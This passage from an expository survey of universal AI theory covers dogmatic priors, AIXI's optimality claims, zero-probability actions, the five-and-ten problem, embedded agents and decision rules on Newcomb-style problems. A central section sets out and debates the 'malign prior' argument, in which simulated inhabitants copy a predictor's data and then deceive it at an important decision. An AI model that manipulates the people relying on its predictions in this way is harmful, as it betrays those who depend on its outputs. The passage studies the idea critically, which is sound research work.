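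There is no accepted definition of a natural machine that would rule out such machines. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine each have a short interpreter for the other. The dogmatic machine can pass this test. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it needs only about seven bits to imitate the standard machine, and the standard machine can imitate it with little more than a description of $\pi$. The test also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight each machine by how easily the others simulate it, but the stable set of weights he sought does not exist.

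Using universes as hypotheses can strengthen a dogmatic prior, because the agent's obedience then counts as evidence, as pressing the button did in the lamp example. If the agent obeys $\pi$ with probability 0.9 at each step in a dogmatic universe and 0.5 in a harmless one, ten acts of obedience multiply the odds of the dogmatic universe against the harmless one by about 357. Obedience would not favor the dogmatic universe over a harmless one with an equally obedient agent, so the strength of the effect depends heavily on how much prior weight such harmless universes have.

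### Which claims of optimality survive

Before 2015, several theorems seemed to show that AIXI was the best possible agent. Leike and Hutter's results leave little of this:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some (Pareto optimality) | True of every policy |
| Highest expected reward on average over all environments, weighted by the prior | True of AIXI only if the average uses AIXI's own reference machine |
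| Value approaches the best possible in every computable environment | Impossible for any agent |
| The same, but only on average over time | False for AIXI, true for an agent with extra exploration |
| The agent learns the value of its own policy | True of AIXI |

Pareto optimality is a weak criterion here because the list of environments is so long. Suppose a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment. Then the two act differently after some history. The list also contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, so it doesn't Pareto-dominate $\pi$.

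Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the weighted average in 2007, and it is the usual formal measure of an agent's intelligence. If one machine defines the measure and another defines AIXI's prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. An agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum if a suitable machine defines the measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since it is unbeatable only by the standards of its own prior.

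They trace the problem to a lack of exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and in the long run its average performance approaches the best possible, whichever reference machine is used. But it must take actions it has good reason to think are disastrous. An agent can also meet this criterion by walking into a trap with no way out, because it will soon be doing as well as any agent can do there.

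Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, made an early attempt to reduce the dependence on the machine. In Kosoy's setting, a designer looks for the program that would earn the most reward on given hardware, averaged over a simplicity prior. The hardware is part of the world, so the world can respond to the program's code as well as to its actions. Kosoy imagines a prior that strongly favours a universe where creatures called Snarks richly reward any robot whose code is all zeros and eat every other robot. The best program is then a string of zeros, which can't learn anything.

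Kosoy's solution uses two machines, a child and an adult. The child sees everything the adult sees but has no outputs of its own. It writes a program for the adult, and the hardware copies this program to the adult at a time the operators set. The designer judges the child only by the program it writes, so rewards for the child's own code no longer matter. The child can also find out whether there are any Snarks before the adult program starts.

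Kosoy did not prove that this makes the choice of machine unimportant, but named proving it as a goal. Against a dogmatic prior, the childhood helps only if somebody tries the forbidden actions while the agent is watching. Kosoy suggests running a demonstration program that explores. One ordinary reward after a forbidden action would refute the dogmatic hypothesis, but if the hypothesis were true, the test would be ruinous.

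### The argument that the prior is malign

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the simplicity prior may itself be malign, even on a reasonable machine. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, developed the argument in more detail. Suppose that somebody uses the prior to predict the data from a camera, and will base an important decision on the prediction. The argument has five premises:

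1. The prior takes account of a program's length but not of its running time. A short program may therefore simulate a whole universe for billions of years.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some universes with very short programs. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Xu estimates that the rule, a starting pattern and an instruction for which cell to read as output take about 16 bytes in all, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent life.
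3. The inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple. They can then infer that what happens at certain easily described places in their universe affects the simplicity prior.
4. Some of them may want influence or resources in other universes, and work out who uses the prior to make important decisions.
5. They take control of the places that a short program would read, and reproduce the user's data there. Their universe gains weight as a hypothesis with each correct prediction. When the decision comes, they change the output to suit themselves.

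Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns on the user need not be longer than one that just predicts well. The program can contain only the physics of a world whose inhabitants come up with the betrayal themselves.

The influence is acausal because no signal passes between the two universes. The user's probabilities are a sum over programs, one of which determines what the inhabitants do. The inhabitants choose their output by reasoning about the user.

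For AIXI, the output would include rewards. The inhabitants could copy AIXI's normal percepts and stop all reward after any action they dislike. AIXI would then have something like a dogmatic prior, although no designer chose it.

### Comparing the malign program with the honest one

The honest hypothesis is a program that simulates the user's own universe and reads off the camera's data. Roughly, the two lengths are

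$$\ell_{\text{honest}} = K(\text{user's universe}) + K(\text{camera}\mid\text{user's universe})$$

$$\ell_{\text{malign}} = K(\text{other universe}) + K(\text{channel}\mid\text{other universe}) + \log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

where the channel is the place that the program reads and $s$ is the probability that the inhabitants reproduce this particular user's data there.

Xu guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is making an important decision with this prior and on this machine. Specifying a universe with intelligent life takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes, which is negligible by comparison. But every program that fits the data needs the million bytes, so the outcome depends on the difference in length between the competing programs.

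The inhabitants do have one clear advantage, which is that they can ignore universes where nobody uses the prior, or where the reference machine makes their own universe complicated. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases they could raise $s$ by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, which saves 30 to 40 bits. People in this debate call the saving the anthropic update. Xu suggests that a user could remove much of it by letting an unpredictable detail of history determine the reference machine. This fails if the inhabitants can cooperate with other civilizations or simulate that history with little computation.

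In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes once rejecting the argument because the malign program, like the honest one, has to specify the user's planet. Wyeth came to think that specifying the planet takes the malign program few extra bits, because the inhabitants of the other universe look only for beings who make decisions. The honest program has to specify that the data come from a sensor on a robot rather than, say, the inside of a star, because the simplicity prior does not favour data that somebody is using to make predictions. Wyeth is unsure whether this takes more bits than the physics of the other universe, but now thinks that the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

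Kosoy, in a review of Xu's essay, sees the same weakness in any powerful agent that favours simple hypotheses about its own percepts. Such hypotheses need a rule that connects the physics of a world to what the agent sees, and the malign ones need fewer bits to specify it. On this view, penalizing slow programs doesn't help much. Replacing environments with universes in the sense used here wouldn't help either, since those also describe only the agent's own actions and percepts. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks that the simplicity prior contributes little and that a more general argument can replace this one.

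People also disagree about whether the number of simulations matters. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai imagines a civilization that runs a trillion physical reconstructions of the user's world. If each is about as easy to locate as the original, together they have far more weight. A commenter on Wyeth's essay denies that a trillion copies count for a trillion times as much as one, because a program has to specify a particular copy. Picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which would cancel the gain.

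### Whether the inhabitants could carry it out

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* questions whether the inhabitants could control the output at all. They live in the program's working memory, and the program's output has no effect on that memory, so they can't observe which events the program reports, however well they understand their physics. In the critic's example, a machine with 80 output instructions and three options for each has $3^{80}$ possible output rules, and the inhabitants can't tell from what they see which rule the program uses.

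Christiano answered that the senders don't need to know the output rule. They can write the same message in many conspicuous ways, such as in very energetic particles or in giant structures. Programs that read something else, or misread the message, fail to match the user's past data and are ruled out. Christiano added that the honest program also needs an output rule, which must happen to read a camera whose builders knew nothing about the program. An output rule should take fewer bits if it reads a signal designed to be easy to read.

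The critic then put rough numbers on each step, and compared the total with a program that selects the data of important decision-makers directly, without any inhabitants:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life evolves | 18 |
| The program has not yet produced any output | 18 |
| The inhabitants guess well which output they control | 40 |
| They decide to reproduce the data of important users | 15 |
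| They decide to deceive the user in the end | 5 |
| Total | 96 |
| Direct program, with no inhabitants | 30 |

The direct program makes the same selection and never betrays the user. Even after the critic lowered the third figure to 25, the direct program was 51 bits shorter, which gives it about two quadrillion times the weight. Christiano objected that the last two steps imply that only one civilization in a million would try, which seemed surprisingly low to him. The direct program must also recognize an important prediction somewhere in a simulated world, and Christiano thought it would almost certainly be simpler to recognize some pattern that a civilization had made on purpose. Neither Christiano nor the critic could measure the programs' lengths, so the comparison remains a matter of judgment.

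The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The simplicity prior is uncomputable, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can study users of some computable substitute, and nobody has shown that this would let them influence the real prior. The simulation would also be too slow. Any good substitute runs many programs, including the one that contains the inhabitants, so a simulation of its users would contain a slower copy of the inhabitants' own world. By the time the simulation reached the moment when the user reads the inhabitants' output, that moment would be long past in their own world.

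Those who replied pointed out that a program can approach the prior from below, and that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can often guess what will impress a government without simulating it. This argument seems right for crude influence, such as making one's preferences conspicuous to anyone who might look, but less convincing for precise control over a single decision. nostalgebraist also doubts that the inhabitants could foresee the user's distant future well enough to know what output they want.

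### Whether evidence would defeat the malign hypothesis

A false hypothesis usually loses weight because it predicts badly, but the malign hypothesis predicts as well as the honest one until the inhabitants intervene. Wyeth argues that it still loses weight, because a complete malign hypothesis has to specify when the intervention happens, and that takes few bits only if the time step has a short description. Such time steps become rarer as time passes. Fewer than 1,024 of the first million have a description shorter than ten bits. Each one that passes without an intervention rules out the hypotheses that placed the intervention there.

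Wyeth concedes that this process is slow and that fear of an intervention could affect the user for many years, particularly around important decisions. Dai suggests that the simulators could also keep starting new copies from the present state of the user's world, so that their total weight never falls. A commenter on Wyeth's essay adds that threats can stay credible longer than promises, because a broken promise is visible, but an agent that gives in to a threat never finds out whether it was real.

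The bound on total prediction error limits how much error there can be over all time, but not when the errors occur. As another commenter points out, a hypothesis with a perfect record can make its one false prediction at the decision that matters most. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the inhabitants would have to evolve early in a simple universe, care a great deal about other universes, and have enough computing power to simulate them.

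Some commenters think a better decision theory would remove the danger, because the inhabitants would have no reason to simulate an agent that would never give in to such pressure. Others reply that an agent can't resist a manipulation it doesn't recognize. The agent uses its prior to learn what situation it is in, and a malign hypothesis looks to it like any other belief about the world.

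## Limiting the actions and policies the agent considers

A bad prior can make an agent misestimate the value of an action. An agent that treats its actions as evidence can also fail to get any estimate. It evaluates an action by working out how likely different states of the world are given that it takes that action, and if it is certain that it won't, those probabilities are undefined. The designer therefore has to give every action a nonzero probability in the agent's model. But there are also reasons to limit the options the agent considers, since it would never carry out some plans and some programs are too large to run.

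### Actions with probability zero

If a universe assigns an action zero probability, the conditional probabilities of what follows that action are undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing zero by zero. The same is true of the agent's whole mixture $\rho$ if it assigns zero probability to action $a$ after history $h$.

Two conditions prevent this. The first, from Everitt and colleagues, is action-positivity. Their agent has a model $\mu$ with a hidden state $s$, such as the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, and they require that for every $s$, history and action

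$$\mu(h \mid s) > 0 \;\implies\; \mu(a \mid s, h) > 0$$

The second is the grain of uncertainty, which Meulemans and colleagues require only of the mixture as a whole: $\rho(ha)$ must always be positive.

Action-positivity is stricter about actions, since it must hold in each hidden state separately. It rules out a perfect predictor, because if the box is full only when the agent is certain to take one box, then taking both has probability zero in the state "full". Everitt and colleagues therefore give their predictor a positive error rate $\varepsilon$. The grain of uncertainty allows a universe with a perfect predictor, as long as other universes on the list give positive probability to the actions it rules out. Action-positivity suits a causal agent, which leaves the weight of every hidden state unchanged when it evaluates an action and so needs a prediction in each of them.

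Neither condition makes the predictions accurate. Meulemans and colleagues need the grain of truth for their convergence theorem and add the grain of uncertainty only so that a best policy is well defined. Everitt and colleagues accept a mismatch between their agent's policy, which is deterministic, and its model, which always leaves some doubt about what the agent will do.

### Who judges an improbable action

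A positive probability makes the division possible, but the result can still be absurd. Suppose an agent may take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and its model contains two universes. In the ordinary one, the agent almost always takes the \$5. In the other, a hardware fault makes it choose at random and stops it from keeping any money.

| | Ordinary universe | Faulty universe |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.999 | 0.001 |
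| Chance that the agent takes the \$10 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| What the \$5 bill is worth | \$5 | \$0 |
| What the \$10 bill is worth | \$10 | \$0 |

Nearly all of the probability of taking the \$10 comes from the faulty universe:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{take ten}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.998$$

So the agent values the \$10 bill at about 2 cents and the \$5 bill at almost \$5. It takes the \$5, which confirms its belief that it normally does. It would choose the \$10 only if it expected to do so in the ordinary universe more than about once in 2,000 times. An agent that learns only from percepts keeps the probability of the fault at 0.001, values the \$10 bill at \$9.99, and takes it.

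The same reasoning is harmless in an agent that nearly always takes the \$10. Such an agent would see taking the \$5 as a sign of a fault, and would go on taking the \$10.

The simplest way to add a little uncertainty, including one universe where everything happens at random, has a similar effect. Suppose that pulling a certain lever is impossible in every other universe, and that random rewards average 0.5. The agent then values pulling the lever at 0.5, whether the lever really delivers a prize or destroys the machine. If the agent's usual action is worth 0.4, it pulls the lever. Every universe except the random one then has a weight of zero, and Bayes's rule can never raise a weight from zero, so the agent permanently loses everything it knew about the world.

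A universal agent's list is much richer and includes many universes in which the agent pulls the lever for some ordinary reason. But the problem may grow as the agent learns. Meulemans and colleagues show that, with a grain of truth, the self-model converges to the agent's real policy. If that policy is deterministic, the self-model's probabilities for all other actions shrink towards zero, and the agent has to judge those actions by whichever universes still make them likely. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that these judgments are accurate, because it covers only the history that actually occurs.

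An optimal planner with a grain of uncertainty still chooses the best of all policies according to the mixture's predictions, but these predictions can be far from the truth for actions that the agent hardly ever takes.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can fall into the same trap without any faulty universe. The five-and-ten problem is the standard example. A program must choose \$5 or \$10, and the world, another short program, pays whatever amount it chooses. The agent knows both programs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of this form:

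"If I take five, I get $x$, and if I take ten, I get $y$."

If the agent finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. With enough time to search, the agent always finds one and takes the \$5, even though it looks as if no such proof could exist.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, a statement $P$ has a proof whenever one can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true". Let $P$ be "if I take five, I get 5, and if I take ten, I get 0". Suppose that $P$ had a proof. The agent would find it and take the \$5. The first half of $P$ would then be true, because the world pays 5. The second half would also be true, because the agent does not take the ten and logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. One can therefore prove in the agent's own logic that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. By Löb's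 theorem, $P$ then has a proof, so the agent finds it and takes the \$5.

The proof is valid, and \$0 is a "correct" payoff for an action that never happens. Changing the rules of the proof search helps only in easy cases. An agent that prefers the shortest proof about each action takes the \$10 here, since the proof of its actual payoff is very short. If the world's program is harder to analyse, the misleading proof can be shorter.

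Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the problem for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among simple betting programs, called traders. One trader can spend all its money on conditional bets that make an action look bad. The agent then avoids the action, so the condition is false and those bets never count. The trader's bets about the action the agent does take are accurate, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

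### Reading the source code, and exploring at random

An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives every logical truth a probability of one. If it knows its own source code and all of the code's inputs, it knows what it will do. It then gives every other action a probability of zero, and both conditions fail. The conditions therefore allow the agent to know its source code only if it can't work out its next action with certainty.

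The hardware does not provide enough doubt, even though a cosmic ray could always flip a bit. An agent that relies on this possibility judges an unusual action by what happens to machines that cosmic rays have damaged, which is the error in the two-bill example.

Forced exploration is a better source of doubt. The designer makes the agent occasionally act at random, so that every action has a positive probability in fact as well as in the agent's model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes a universal agent of this kind, called AIQI. AIQI directly predicts the total reward that would follow each action, without modeling the environment. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest prediction, and with probability $\tau$ it chooses uniformly at random from all its actions. With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, it takes each action with probability at least 0.5%.

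This is enough in the two-bill case. A working machine in the ordinary universe would randomly choose the \$10 about once in 200 rounds. That is ten times the once-in-2,000 threshold, so the agent soon learns that the \$10 bill is worth \$10 and switches to it. It still takes the \$5 in one round out of 200, so it averages \$9.975 instead of \$10.

A general theorem also shows that, given a grain of truth, one can choose AIQI's settings so that its value eventually stays within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for margins below 1/4. An agent limited to policies that always keep some randomness therefore loses a little reward at each step but gains a guarantee that AIXI lacks. As with BayesExp, the loss may be large in a world with traps.

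The agent must also be unable to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat exploratory steps as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

Exploration can mislead an agent that faces predictors, even when it works as intended. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor that has read its code but can't foresee its random choices. While the agent normally takes one box, the opaque box is full, so it gets \$1,000,000 by habit and \$1,001,000 when it randomly takes both. If it switches to normally taking both, the opaque box is empty, so it gets \$1,000 by habit and nothing when it randomly takes one. Under either habit, the agent's records show that taking both pays \$1,000 more, so an agent that compares actions this way settles on taking both and earns about \$1,000 a round. Random exploration measures the effect of taking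 both boxes unpredictably, but not the effect of being an agent that reliably takes both.

### Plans the agent would not carry out

An agent may also treat its whole plan as evidence, not just its next action, but this brings back the division by zero. A plan's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities of the actions it prescribes. If the model assigns each action probability 0.99, the agent follows the plan for 100 steps with probability 0.37, for 1,000 steps with probability 0.00004, and forever with probability zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore give the agent a finite lifetime $m$. The agent counts only rewards up to step $m$, so a plan covers finitely many steps and keeps a positive probability.

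The limit changes the agent's decisions near step $m$. At step $m$ the agent takes any available reward, even if doing so causes a disaster one step later. Calling the agent optimal now means that no plan does better up to step $m$.

A plan can affect the agent's beliefs in another odd way. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and the agent plans to stand on its head if it rains and to walk to work if it doesn't. Its model says that it stands on its head in the rain with probability 0.01 and walks to work on dry days with probability 0.99. Then

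$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{plan}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.99} = 0.01$$

By planning something ridiculous for rainy days, the agent has talked itself into expecting a dry one.

Everitt and colleagues prevent this by admitting only time-consistent plans. A plan is time-consistent if, after every possible history up to step $m$, the action it prescribes is the best one by the agent's own valuation at that point, assuming the agent keeps to the plan from then on. Once it is raining, standing on one's head is usually worse than putting up an umbrella, so the plan is not admissible. However, if the improbable act were the best thing to do in the rain, the plan would remain admissible and the agent would again expect less rain. Everitt and colleagues say only that most such plans fail the test.

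The fixed lifetime also makes consistent planning possible. For example, an agent might play a game where it can cash in once and receives \$$k$ if it does so at step $k$. If it always looks exactly two steps ahead, it plans at every step to wait for one more dollar, so it never cashes in. With a fixed last step $m$, it waits until then and collects \$$m$.

An agent limited to time-consistent plans is optimal only among plans it can rely on itself to carry out, and this limit can exclude good plans as well as silly ones. In Newcomb with Looking, Everitt and colleagues calculate the value of each plan for a predictor with a 1% error rate. For an agent that treats its whole plan as evidence, two plans are tied for best at \$990,000. The agent can leave the box closed and take only that box, or look inside and take only that box whatever it contains. The second plan isn't time-consistent, because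 once the agent has seen a full box, taking both is worth \$1,001,000 and taking one is worth \$1,000,000. So the agent chooses not to look. It loses nothing here, but if it had to pay \$100 to keep the lid closed, its best time-consistent plan would be worth \$100 less than the excluded one.

### Programs that can prove they do not overrate themselves

To make the agent computable, Hutter's AIXI*tl* limits programs to length $l$ and computing time $t$ per step. A program that overruns its time gets the lowest rating for that step.

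At each step AIXI*tl* runs every admitted program, and each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect. AIXI*tl* takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. This rule would be useless on its own, because a program could report the maximum every time. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* therefore restricts the choice to "valid approximations", which are programs whose estimate is never higher than their true expected reward under AIXI's mixture $\xi$. The true value can't be computed, but a program that approaches it from below, stops early and reports the result provably never overestimates it.

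Before its first action, AIXI*tl* checks every string up to length $l_P$ as a possible proof and keeps the programs for which it finds a valid one. This takes time on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. It then runs the programs it kept, up to $2^l$ of them, at every step.

Here is how the contest might turn out with three programs:

| Program | True expected reward | Its own estimate | Short proof that it never overrates itself |
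|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

AIXI would do at least as well as A. AIXI*tl* can't admit A, and it prefers C to B because C's estimate is higher. This is consistent with the optimality theorem for AIXI*tl*, which implies that, after any history, AIXI*tl*'s estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof. So AIXI*tl* is the best of the admitted programs at justifying its actions, but not necessarily at earning rewards. A program may find good actions quickly but need far too long to prove their value, and some valid programs may have no proof of validity.

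Switching between programs also creates a difficulty, because the program that wins at one step has to continue from whatever earlier winners did.

The computing limits make AIXI*tl* computable, so an environment that contains a copy of it is also computable and is on AIXI's list, unlike an environment that contains a full AIXI. But none of the admitted programs can predict the copy by running it, because that would take about $2^l$ times as long as each program is allowed. They need a faster way to work out what the copy will do. AIXI*tl* also does not treat its own action as evidence about the copy, because it evaluates programs with the same mixture of environments as AIXI.

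### An agent that the universe runs

All these agents still compute their decisions outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in two steps. First they let the agent and the environment share storage, so that the environment can read and overwrite the agent's memory. Then they let the environment carry out all the agent's computations.

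The agent is now just a string of bits in the universe, and there are no separate actions or percepts. Call the string at step $k$ $x_k$. The universe runs it and produces the next string with a probability $P(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})$. The new string may be the old one with a few memories added, an improved version, or a heap of scrap. With a utility function $u$ that scores the sequence of strings so far and discount weights $\gamma_k$, the value of a sequence is

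$$V(x_{1:k}) = \sum_{x_{k+1}} P(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})\,\big[\gamma_{k+1}\,u(x_{1:k+1}) + V(x_{1:k+1})\big]$$

The best agent is the string $x_1$ with the highest value among all strings of at most $l$ bits. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the limit is necessary because, if nothing is known about the universe, the best string might be infinitely long. The limit would be unnecessary in a finite universe. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), which also models an agent that its environment simulates, the world itself imposes a limit, because the agent has room for only a finite number of internal states and its capacity can't exceed that number.

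The only choice in the definition is the first string, which a designer chooses from outside. This avoids the division by zero because the designer compares different agents, so the agent never has to ask what would happen if it did something that it won't do. A string that takes the \$10 bill scores higher than one that takes the \$5.

Other decisions change as well. If Newcomb's predictor reads the string before filling the box, the best string makes the agent take one box, even when the agent can look inside first. In a prisoner's dilemma, a string that makes the agent cooperate does better if the universe creates the opponent by copying whatever string the designer puts in, but a string that makes it defect does better if the opponent is a fixed program that can't react to the string.

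The optimality claim is that the agent has "the highest expected utility of any string up to $l$ bits". Unlike AIXI*tl*'s claim, it accounts for the time the agent needs to think, because the universe keeps changing while it runs the string. Orseau and Ring present it as the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents.

But the definition depends entirely on $P$, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the framework has no formula for inferring $P$ from observations, since it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. Any learning has to happen inside the string. If the designer uses a simplicity prior for $P$, the choice of programming language matters as much as before, and Kosoy's Snarks could again make a string of zeros the best agent.

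Some people also object that choosing a string is engineering rather than decision theory. If the universe can reward any detail of the code, the best string may be a tool that fits one particular world and makes no real choices. This objection seems right for worlds where rewards depend on how a program is written. It is weaker where predictors respond only to what the program does, as in Newcomb's problem.

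An agent that can rewrite itself also has to judge its successors. The logicians Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem using a model based on formal logic, in a working paper announced in *New paper* (2014) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found that simple approaches fail in one of two ways. The agent may trust its later versions so readily that it can put off an important task forever, with each version relying on the next to do it. Or it may trust them so little that it can't justify even an obviously safe change. The second failure comes from Löb's theorem, as does the agent's choice of the \$5 bill.

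## What an action counts as evidence for

Once every action has a positive probability, an agent can work out what taking each one would be evidence for, but it still has to decide whether to use that evidence. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can treat its choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, or it can ignore that evidence. If it faces several choices in a row, it can also treat the choices it plans to make later as evidence. Everitt and colleagues turned these options into three decision rules for an agent that acts repeatedly and compared them on five problems.

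### Three rules for predicting the next percept

Their agent's model $\mu$ covers the hidden state $s$ and the whole history, and the state may influence actions as well as percepts:

$$\mu(s, h_{<t}) = \mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\mu(a_i \mid s, h_{<i})\;\mu(e_i \mid s, h_{<i}a_i)$$

The agent values a policy $\pi$ by adding the utility $u$ of the next percept to the value of what follows, up to its last step $m$:

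$$V^\pi(h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{e_t} P(e_t)\,\big(u(e_t) + V^\pi(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big)$$

All three rules use this formula. They differ only in the probability $P(e_t)$:

| Rule | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t,\ \pi_{t+1:m})$ |
| Causal | $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t},\ \mathrm{do}(a_t))$ |

Here $\pi_{t+1:m}$ is the event that the agent follows $\pi$ from step $t+1$ to step $m$. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and stands for an outside intervention. To calculate its effect, one deletes the factor $\mu(a_t \mid s, h_{<t})$ from the product above, because an action set from outside has no cause inside the model.

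Proposition 10 of the paper writes each prediction as a sum over the hidden state:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{action-evidential:}\quad & \sum_s \mu(s \mid h_{<t}a_t)\;\mu(e_t \mid s, h_{<t}a_t)\\
\text{policy-evidential:}\quad & \sum_s \mu(s \mid h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})\;\mu(e_t \mid s, h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})\\
\text{causal:}\quad & \sum_s \mu(s \mid h_{<t})\;\mu(e_t \mid s, h_{<t}a_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The action-evidential and causal sums have the same last factor, so agents that follow these rules agree about what an action does in each hidden state and disagree only about how likely each state is. The policy-evidential rule changes both factors, so a plan can affect the forecast even when the agent knows the hidden state, which is how a plan to stand on one's head in the rain made rain less likely.

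The evidential rule has two versions because later actions in a plan can also be evidence about the hidden state. Conditioning on a later action $a_i$ keeps the factor $\mu(a_i \mid s, h_{<i})$, which may be larger in some hidden states than in others. Intervening on that action removes the factor and leaves only the probabilities of later percepts, which sum to one over all possible futures. Intervening on the whole plan therefore gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone, so there is only one causal rule.

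### Newcomb's problem, with a contract and with a lid

Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time and, before the agent considers its choice, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given that the agent takes one box, and 0.01 given that it takes both. The two evidential rules agree when the agent has only one choice to make.

| | Evidential value | Causal value |
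|---|---|---|
| One box | $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$ | $0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000$ |
| Both boxes | $1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 11{,}000$ | $1{,}000 + 0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 501{,}000$ |

The evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The causal agent takes both regardless of the predictor's accuracy or the prior odds. It expects \$501,000 from taking both, but agents that do so average \$11,000 in the same model. Even if it knew this and put the chance of a full box at 1%, it would still take both, because it would expect \$11,000 from both boxes and \$10,000 from one.

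In another version, the agent can first pay \$300,000 to sign a contract that fines it \$2,000 for taking both boxes. The predictor sees the signature and fills the box. After signing, the agent nets \$700,000 by taking one box and \$699,000 by taking both, so every agent that signs takes one box. Both evidential agents refuse the contract because they expect \$990,000 without it. The causal agent expects \$501,000 without it, so it signs to keep itself from taking both boxes later, and would do so at any price below \$499,000. If the predictor had already made the prediction, the contract could not cause the box to be full, and the causal agent would not sign.

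The third version is Newcomb with Looking. Leike and Everitt published code that computes the values of the plans from the definitions:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

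(Two more plans, in which the choice depends on what the agent sees, are worth \$500,500 under every rule.)

The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks. Both evidential agents leave the lid closed, because they know that after looking they would take both. The action-evidential agent would pay up to \$489,000 to avoid looking and the policy-evidential agent up to \$979,000, so at a price of \$600,000 only the policy-evidential agent would keep the lid closed.

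The policy-evidential agent has the better forecast here. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat its choice to look as evidence about the box's contents, so it expects to find the box full half the time. But it already knows it will take both boxes afterwards, and in its own model only 1% of agents that do so have a full box.

### The kitten and the doctor

The toxoplasmosis problem is meant to make the evidential rules look bad. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is worth 1 and having the parasite costs 10. Half of all agents are infected. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time, but petting does not cause infection. (Older versions of the problem use a gene that causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking. Everitt and colleagues avoid this version because smoking really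 does cause cancer.)

An agent that pets the kitten is infected with probability 0.8, and one that doesn't with probability 0.2. So the evidential value of petting is $0.8 \times (-9) + 0.2 \times 1 = -7$, and that of not petting is $0.2 \times (-10) = -2$. The evidential agent therefore does not pet the kitten. The causal agent uses an infection probability of 0.5 for both actions, calculates a value of $-4$ for petting and $-5$ for not petting, and pets the kitten.

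In the sequential version, the agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. If it stays away and is healthy, it always meets a kitten. If it is infected, it meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill straight away. Both evidential agents would leave a kitten alone, but they disagree about the doctor:

| If the agent stays away | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
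|---|---|---|
| Probability of falling ill at once | 2/5 | 10/31 |
| Probability of meeting a kitten | 3/5 | 21/31 |
| Value | $-30/7 \approx -4.3$ | $-110/31 \approx -3.5$ |

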